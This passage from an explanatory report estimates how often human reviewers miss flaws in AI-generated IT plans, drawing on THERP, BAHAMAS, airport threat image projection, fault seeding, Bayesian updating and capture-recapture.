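In a nuclear risk assessment, system analysts study how failures combine, and Bell and Swain insist that the human reliability analyst work closely with them. A hospital that gets its plan from a language model may have no system analysts. It could ask someone to record what each step changes and relies on, then list the pairs in which one step changes something the other relies on, for the reviewer to check. The list would include steps 15 and 33, because step 15 changes the backup that step 33 relies on. Checking listed pairs is closer to the kind of check the table covers, but the table can't be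 used to estimate the chance that the list is incomplete.

### BAHAMAS and errors in software development

The closest precedent for using THERP on this kind of work is Idaho National Laboratory's Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software (BAHAMAS). It is used when there is little test data, to estimate how often software in a nuclear plant's control systems will fail. In *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2021) reason that software fails because it contains faults, most of which come from human errors during development. If HRA can estimate how often developers make errors, a network of conditional probabilities can turn those estimates into a probability that the software will fail.

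Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, give a fuller version. The analyst divides development into six stages, lists the tasks in each, and decides which types of error each task could involve:

| Type of error | Median HEP | Error factor | Basis in THERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.0001 | 30 | A team's diagnosis of an abnormal event, with an hour available |
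| Simple diagnosis | 0.00001 | 30 | As above, with less stress or more time |
| Omission | 0.003 | 5 | The default when no suitable HEP exists |
| Commission | 0.003 | 5 | The same default |

A task that could involve an error of either omission or commission gets a human error probability (HEP) of 0.006. The sum of the HEPs for a stage is the probability that developers introduce a defect in that stage.

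Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Introduction*, part of the method's online manual, acknowledges that THERP has no guidance on writing technical documents or code. The method treats defining a software project as similar to diagnosing an abnormal event, because both involve a new problem. The similarity seems weak, since operators diagnose an event from alarms and displays, while a software team starts from what its customers want. Shorthill and colleagues use the diagnosis values without adjusting them for differences between the tasks, because THERP's adjustment rules "do not apply well" to software development.

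BAHAMAS does not use THERP's checking values at all. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Removal* mentions that THERP treats checkers as a way to recover from errors, but the method has its own formula for reviews:

share of defects remaining = e^(−4 × coverage × number of reviews)

Coverage is the proportion of relevant prompts, such as "side effect" and "rare situations", that the reviewers considered. With full coverage, the formula gives 1.8% of defects remaining after one review and 0.03% after two. THERP's table would give 10% remaining after a routine check with written materials and 5% after a second checker, which is about 150 times the formula's figure for two reviews. In the formula, every full review removes the same proportion of the remaining defects, as if reviewers' misses were independent. Shorthill and colleagues say their results do not include uncertainty about the formula's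 shape.

Idaho National Laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation* also leaves out failures that require a combination of defects, because it explicitly assumes that software never has two active defects at once.

Neither account of BAHAMAS compares its predictions with later software failures. In the 2021 case study, Shorthill and colleagues started with operating records of similar safety software, which had responded to 4,457 demands without a failure. Combining these with a prior assumption gave a failure probability of 0.000204. They used THERP only to compare the software they were studying with typical software of its kind:

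0.000204 × (0.01179 / 0.01285) = 0.000187

The fractions are the probabilities that the specific and the typical software contain faults. THERP thus changed the answer by only 8%. If every HEP had been ten times higher, the ratio would have been almost the same, so even an exactly correct prediction would be poor evidence for THERP's values. Testing the prediction would also take a long time, since 4,457 more demands would produce less than one failure on average. Shorthill and colleagues call THERP "aging", suggest that another HRA method might suit software better, and leave validating the comparison between systems to later work.

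The calculation in the 2024 version has no such scaling, so the HEPs matter much more. But Shorthill and colleagues present its results as demonstrations based on limited design and testing information. Better tests may not be possible until records improve. Liu, Ma and Lane reported in July 2026 that operating experience with digital control systems is limited and that the systems' failure modes lack a consistent classification. *Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis* compares an estimate for a sensor with the sensor's operating record, but the estimate comes from ORCAS, a related method that uses test evidence and defects found in the software.

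BAHAMAS shows that some specialists are willing to extend THERP to knowledge work. It gives no evidence that the extension is accurate, and it doesn't extend the values a plan reviewer would need.

### When a rough value is better than none

An analyst might accept all of these objections and still prefer an estimate of 0.1 to none. If the hospital's risk assessment records only that a person approves every step, readers may assume the miss rate is zero. Even a poor estimate would remind them that reviewers miss errors.

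Whether it would improve the hospital's decisions depends on the decision. Suppose each plan contains one flaw on average, an undetected flaw costs $100,000, and a full rehearsal of the move would prevent the loss. The expected loss per plan without a rehearsal is:

| Miss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect review) | $0 |
| 0.1 (THERP) | $10,000 |
| 0.7 (assumed true value) | $70,000 |
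| 1 (no credit for review) | $100,000 |

If a rehearsal costs $5,000, the hospital would skip it if it assumed perfect review but would correctly hold it if it used THERP's value, even though that value is seven times too low. If a rehearsal costs $20,000, the hospital should still hold it but would skip it if it used THERP's value.

An estimate that is probably too low can therefore justify adding a safeguard, but not leaving one out. If the hospital is confident that the true miss rate is at least 0.1, it should pay for any rehearsal that costs less than $10,000. It can refuse any that costs more than $100,000, because the expected loss would be no higher than that even if the reviewer missed everything. For a rehearsal priced between those amounts, the hospital needs a better estimate than the table can give.

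People may forget where the 0.1 came from. Bell and Swain tell analysts to record the source of each HEP and the assumptions behind any change to it. For step 12, the hospital's record might read: "The 0.1 comes from THERP's value for a routine check with written materials. It assumes that the reviewer opens the retention policy, and it has not been tested on AI-generated plans."

### The three example steps

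For step 12, the table gives a usable estimate of 0.1, with bounds of 0.02 and 0.5, if the hospital makes sure the reviewer opens the retention policy. The reviewer can then check the step against the policy without special knowledge, and can see the difference between seven years and ten however convincing the explanation is. The same reasoning applies to other lookup steps with a clear, current requirement.

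Written instructions to open the policy might not be enough. In their worked example, Bell and Swain use 0.01 for the probability that an operator leaves out one item when following a long written procedure without check-off boxes. If the reviewer forgot to open the policy at that rate, the miss rate would be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, only slightly above 0.1. But a reviewer who trusts the AI system may skip the policy on purpose, which could be far more common than forgetting. Unless the hospital can confirm that the reviewer opened the policy, such as by asking which line they read, 0.1 is only a lower bound.

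For step 23, the table gives only a lower bound on the miss rate, even if the reviewer calculates the copying time independently. THERP's 0.01 is for taking a measurement, but the reviewer also has to choose the right calculation. Someone who mistakes the link's 10 gigabits per second for 10 gigabytes would get a copying time of just over an hour and approve the six hours in the plan. Panko estimates that people make errors in 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial actions, so 0.01 is probably optimistic, although not every error would make six hours look sufficient.

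The reviewer could also calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. If the hospital has 60 terabytes of records and the plan says 40, a correct calculation from the plan's figure will still give the wrong result. This can happen in any recomputation step that takes its inputs from the plan, so the reviewer should get the inputs from another source.

The table has no usable value for step 41. The tabled 0.1 isn't a safe lower bound, even though judgement is harder than looking something up, because a laboratory manager who knows where the analysers send their results might catch the flaw almost every time. An IT reviewer who doesn't know will almost always miss it, so 0.1 doesn't describe either person. Treating the step as a diagnosis, as BAHAMAS treats the definition of a software project, would be worse, because it would give a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

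The hospital may be able to turn part of step 41 into a lookup step. It could list every device that connects to the old database and require the reviewer to confirm that the plan redirects each one. If the list includes 95% of the devices that matter, and the reviewer overlooks 10% of the missing redirections for devices on the list, the miss rate is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145

The 5% depends on the hospital's records, not the reviewer. Staff could estimate it by picking devices around the building that use the database and checking how many are on the list.

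## Measuring the miss rate of one's own reviewers

The hospital can measure its reviewers' miss rate by planting known flaws in plans and counting how many of those plans they approve. A few dozen planted flaws are enough to show whether THERP's estimate of 0.1 is badly wrong.

### Planting flaws in a plan

Suppose the hospital's IT department reviews an AI-generated plan most weeks. Before the review, someone who will not take part in it copies the plan and puts an error in one step of the copy.

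The seeded flaws should resemble the ones the AI system produces, in roughly the same proportions. For example, changing a retention period creates a lookup flaw, shortening the time allowed for a copy creates a recomputation flaw, and deleting the instruction to redirect a device creates a judgement flaw. A second person should confirm that each change makes the plan wrong, because approving a harmless change is not a miss. They should record each flaw and why it is wrong before the review begins.

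The rate of seeded flaws also has to be realistic. Seeding one flaw per 50-step plan raises the share of flawed steps from 2% to 4%, so it takes 40 plans to collect 40 results. Planting ten flaws in each of four plans would be quicker, but about a fifth of the steps would then be wrong. Since people tend to miss fewer flaws when flaws are common, the hospital would probably underestimate its reviewers' usual miss rate.

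The hospital should tell reviewers that it seeds its plans, since they would resent finding out by accident, but not which steps are seeded. The number of seeded steps should vary from plan to plan, so that a reviewer who finds one has no reason to stop looking. A seeded step must also read like the steps around it. If a person writes it in a different style, the reviewer may spot the style instead of the flaw, so it may be better to ask the AI system to write the wrong step.

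After 40 plans, the results might look like this:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| All other steps | 125 | 1,835 | 1,960 |

The miss rate on seeded flaws is 12 out of 40, or 30%. A seeded flaw counts as caught only if the reviewer gives the right reason for rejecting it.

The false alarm rate takes more work to measure, because some of the other 125 rejected steps may be flawed. Suppose a colleague examines them and finds that 27 are flawed and 98 are sound. The false alarm rate is then 98 out of about 1,930, or 5%.

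Finally, the hospital has to remove every seeded flaw before anyone carries out the plan. The safest way is to execute only the untouched original and use a program to compare it with the reviewed copy, line by line. The reviewer must also check the original version of each seeded step, whether or not they caught the flaw, because nobody has reviewed that version. If the AI system executes the plan, it should have no access to the seeded copy.

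### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have done this for more than 20 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or other weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine shows at once whether the weapon was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

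*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these projections, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a fictional item to 2.9% of the images. Airports typically add one to between 1% and 4% of images, partly to measure screeners and partly to make threats less rare. The hospital's seeding would also make flawed plans less rare, so if it seeded plans for a year and then stopped, its reviewers' miss rate might rise above the one it had measured.

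Telling strong screeners from weak ones with a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 projections per screener. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took 214 projections on average. A hospital that plants one flaw per plan could not test each reviewer that many times. Forty flaws can test the department's average, but they are a poor basis for deciding who needs retraining.

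The airport's test also became less informative over time. Screeners detected a growing share of the fictional items, until most scores were so high that they hardly distinguished one person from another. The number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures every year, but each of its two libraries held only about 1,000. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library, representative of the items screeners have to find.

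The best check on the method came from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real weapons and other prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores on fictional items were more likely to catch the real ones. But screeners overall missed 21% of the real items, a larger share than of the fictional ones. One reason may be that some projected images look unrealistic. Screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method.

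Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate, because the system gave only total counts of rejected bags, and many of those held too much liquid or a laptop that should have been removed. They also argue that airports should continue covert testing. A screener who meets threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe as soon as the machine shows that nothing was projected. A reviewer could likewise suspect a step, learn that it was not planted, and approve it for that reason. The hospital can avoid this by revealing the planted steps only after the reviewer has submitted a decision on the whole plan.

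### Seeded faults in software

Software engineers have used seeding to estimate how many faults remain in a program. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a Simon Fraser University course page, gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones. If they find real faults at the same rate as seeded ones, the program began with 219 / 0.73 = 300 real faults, and 81 remain. The hospital's reviewers caught 70% of the seeded flaws and 27 real ones, so by the same reasoning there were about 39 real flaws and the reviewers missed about 12.

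This works only if seeded and real flaws are equally hard to find. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) trace the method to Mills and cite Musa's objection that seeded faults are much easier to find than real ones.

Handwritten faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared real faults, faults that people had written by hand, and "mutants", which a program creates by simple rules such as changing a constant or deleting a statement. They ran thousands of automated test suites on eight programs. In the only program with real faults, the median suite detected 76% of them and 75% of the mutants. In the seven programs with handwritten faults, the detection rate averaged 22 percentage points lower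 for those faults than for the mutants. The researchers who assembled the handwritten faults had thrown out 38% of the candidates because too many tests detected them, which helps explain why the rest were hard to detect.

Automated tests differ greatly from human reviewers, and one program with real faults is weak evidence. The hospital could still borrow the idea of planting flaws by rule, such as by changing a number, swapping two steps or deleting a step. This would keep its staff from choosing only flaws they find clever, although someone would still have to discard the harmless changes.

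### What a small count can show

Suppose a reviewer catches all of the first 30 seeded flaws. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it were p, the chance of catching 30 in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰, assuming that each result is independent of the others. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

If the reviewer catches all 30 flaws, the upper 95% bound on the miss rate is about 0.095, only just below THERP's 0.1. If the hospital needs a miss rate below 0.05 to meet its standard for the whole plan, the reviewer has to catch 59 flaws in a row to show this at the same confidence level. A bound of 0.01 would take 299.

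When there are some misses, the hospital can combine its count with the tabled value instead of choosing between them. Groth, Smith and colleagues (2013) set out the method in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*. The analyst first expresses the tabled value as a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which describes how plausible each possible miss rate is. It can be read as the result of an imaginary earlier test, with a misses among a + b flaws. THERP's 0.1 could become Beta(1, 9), or one miss in ten flaws. The analyst then adds the real results to the imaginary ones:

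miss rate = (a + misses) / (a + b + seeded flaws)

= (1 + 12) / (10 + 40)

= 0.26

The updated distribution is Beta(13, 37), which gives a 95% probability that the miss rate is between about 0.15 and 0.39. THERP's 0.1 is below that range.

The answer depends on how large the imaginary test was:

| Starting distribution | Imaginary test | Estimate after 12 misses in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | Half a miss in 5 flaws | 0.28 |
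| Beta(1, 9) | 1 miss in 10 | 0.26 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 10 misses in 100 | 0.16 |
| Beta(100, 900) | 100 misses in 1,000 | 0.11 |

All four priors have a mean of 0.1. In the last row, the hospital's reviewers miss three in ten flaws, but the estimate hardly changes because the analyst has treated THERP's value as though it came from a test of 1,000 flaws. Nothing in the handbook justifies that much confidence. Even Beta(1, 9) allows less for high miss rates than THERP does, since it gives only a 5% chance that the miss rate is above 0.28, while THERP's upper bound is 0.5.

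Groth and colleagues start from half a failure, as in the first row. They applied the method to SPAR-H and the four crews of the US study. SPAR-H gave an HEP of 0.167 for the action that followed the loss of feedwater and ruptured tube (event 1C). Three of the four crews failed to finish within 40 minutes, which raised the estimate to 0.50. If the time limit was ignored, only one crew failed, and the estimate rose only to 0.21. The hospital also has to settle firmly what counts as a miss, including whether to count cases where a reviewer approves a step but adds a comment questioning it.

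A low starting value can also keep the data from changing the estimate much. SPAR-H's HEP for event 1A was 0.001, which the method treats as half a failure in 500 attempts. No crew failed, but if all four had, the estimate would have risen only to 0.009. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that their starting distribution is difficult to update with sparse data when errors are improbable. An analyst who used BAHAMAS's 1 in 10,000 for a judgement step would have the same problem.

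The hospital should keep a separate count for each kind of step. THERP's 0.1 is a reasonable starting estimate for lookup steps. For judgement steps, the analyst could begin with Beta(1, 1), which treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If reviewers then missed 7 of 10 judgement flaws, the estimate would be 8/12, or 0.67. A new AI system may make different mistakes, so the hospital should then give less weight to results from the old one.

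### Using two reviewers to estimate what both missed

A hospital that doesn't want to plant errors can estimate its reviewers' miss rate by having two of them work separately. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some deer, mark them and release them. If a third of the deer they catch later carry a mark, they infer that they marked about a third of the herd.

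Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 real flaws in a set of plans, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the flaws, their 10 must be two-thirds of the total:

total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Between them, the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 flaws, so about one remains. The first reviewer missed 2 of the 10 flaws the second found, a miss rate of 20%, and the second missed 4 of the 12 the first found, a miss rate of 33%.

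These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the overlap between the lists. If the two lists had 7 flaws in common instead of 8, the estimated total would be 17 and two flaws would remain unfound. In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) prefer a range to a single figure for this kind of estimate.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the two reviewers miss flaws independently. Suppose the plans really contain 20 flaws, and 5 of them involve laboratory equipment that neither reviewer knows about. Neither reviewer lists any of those 5, so the estimate is still 15. Six flaws remain undetected, instead of the estimated one, and the true miss rates are 40% and 50%.

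Differences in difficulty are enough to cause this, even when every flaw has some chance of being found. In the earlier example, reviewers missed easy flaws 1% of the time and hard ones 91% of the time. Out of 1,000 flaws, two such reviewers would leave 83 undetected on average. Capture-recapture would estimate less than one, because the reviewers' lists would overlap almost completely on the easy flaws. Reviewers who confer also agree more often, which lowers the estimate further. If two specialists each find different flaws, their lists overlap so little that the estimate is too high.

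Briand and colleagues tested the method on software requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected. Most versions underestimated the number of defects, and none was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and improved them with a correction based on past experience. A hospital with two reviewers should therefore treat its estimate as a minimum. An estimate of five remaining flaws means the plan needs more work, but an estimate of zero does not justify ending the review.

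### Flaws that nobody thinks to plant

The main weakness of seeding is that someone has to think of each flaw. If nobody in the IT department knows that the laboratory's analysers use the old database, nobody there will plant the flaw in step 41. The department could seed hundreds of plans and measure a low miss rate while its reviewers missed every flaw of that kind.

The best remedy is to collect flaws that were discovered only after the hospital had carried out a plan, since these are real and at least one reviewer has missed them. If the shutdown in step 41 once cut off the laboratory's results, the hospital could plant similar flaws involving the pharmacy's dispensing machines or the scanners in radiology, because reusing the original would mostly test whether reviewers remember the incident. The hospital could also ask the laboratory and other departments to write flaws, or exchange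 them with another hospital.

These flaws are harder to catch than average, because reviewers would have caught easier ones. Flaws that reviewers have caught are easier than average for the same reason. A fair test needs some of each, and the hospital should report the two miss rates separately, since the overall rate depends on the proportion of each in the test.

Incidents can also show that the seeded flaws were too easy to catch. The hospital estimated from its seeded flaws that reviewers had approved about 12 real ones in the 40 plans. Suppose incidents reveal 20 over the following year. The reviewers caught 27 real flaws and missed at least 20, so their miss rate on real flaws was at least 43%, compared with 30% on the seeded ones. It could be higher still, because some flaws never cause a problem that anyone notices.

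### When there are no data

A hospital about to review its first plan has no counts. It can still calculate the outcome for a range of miss rates and see whether its decision changes.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) does this in a simulation of reviews in the main US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits. To reduce errors, a state can have experienced staff check cases before it pays benefits. The simulation compares two ways to direct their work. In risk-based review, staff search for errors in the cases that a statistical model ranks as riskiest. In combined review, staff first check specific discrepancies that an AI system flags, then search the cases without flags.

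No one had measured how often staff would miss errors in this work. Chohlas-Wood assumed that an ordinary search of one part of a case fails half the time, and that staff fail to correct 20% of the real errors the AI system flags. The simulation then varied these and other assumptions one at a time. For ordinary searches, the results were as follows:

| Chance that an ordinary search fails | States brought below 6% by risk-based review | Cost of risk-based review compared with combined review |
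|---|---|---|
| 50% (main assumption) | 25 of 27 | About 7 times |
| 20% | 27 of 27 | 2.8 times |
| 10% | 27 of 27 | 2.5 times |

The count of 27 includes the District of Columbia, and the last column gives the median among places where both methods reach the target. Combined review remains cheaper at every failure rate tested, so a state could choose it without knowing how good its staff are. But the saving depends heavily on the miss rate, so a state that budgeted for a sevenfold saving might save less. Raising the failure rate for flagged errors from 20% to 40% reduces the number of states that combined review brings below the threshold from 26 to 24.

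Chohlas-Wood tried ordinary searches that were better than the main assumption but none that were worse, although the *BMJ*'s referees missed about 70% of major errors. The simulation also treats the success of each check as independent, but a reviewer who misunderstands a rule about wages may miss the same error in hundreds of cases.

The hospital can first work out which miss rates would change its decision. In the earlier example, where an undetected flaw costs $100,000, a $20,000 rehearsal is worth its cost if the miss rate is above 0.2. If plausible miss rates run from 0.1 to 0.7, the rehearsal may or may not be worth its cost, so it is worth seeding some plans to measure the rate.

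The hospital still needs this exercise after seeding, because it has to guess what share of flaws lie outside its reviewers' knowledge. If 30% do, and reviewers miss all of them, a miss rate of 0.26 on the rest becomes 0.48 overall.

Varying two assumptions together also helps. The chance that a plan contains an undetected flaw rises from 9.5% to 18% if 4% of steps are flawed instead of 2%, and to 64% if the miss rate is also 0.5 instead of 0.1.
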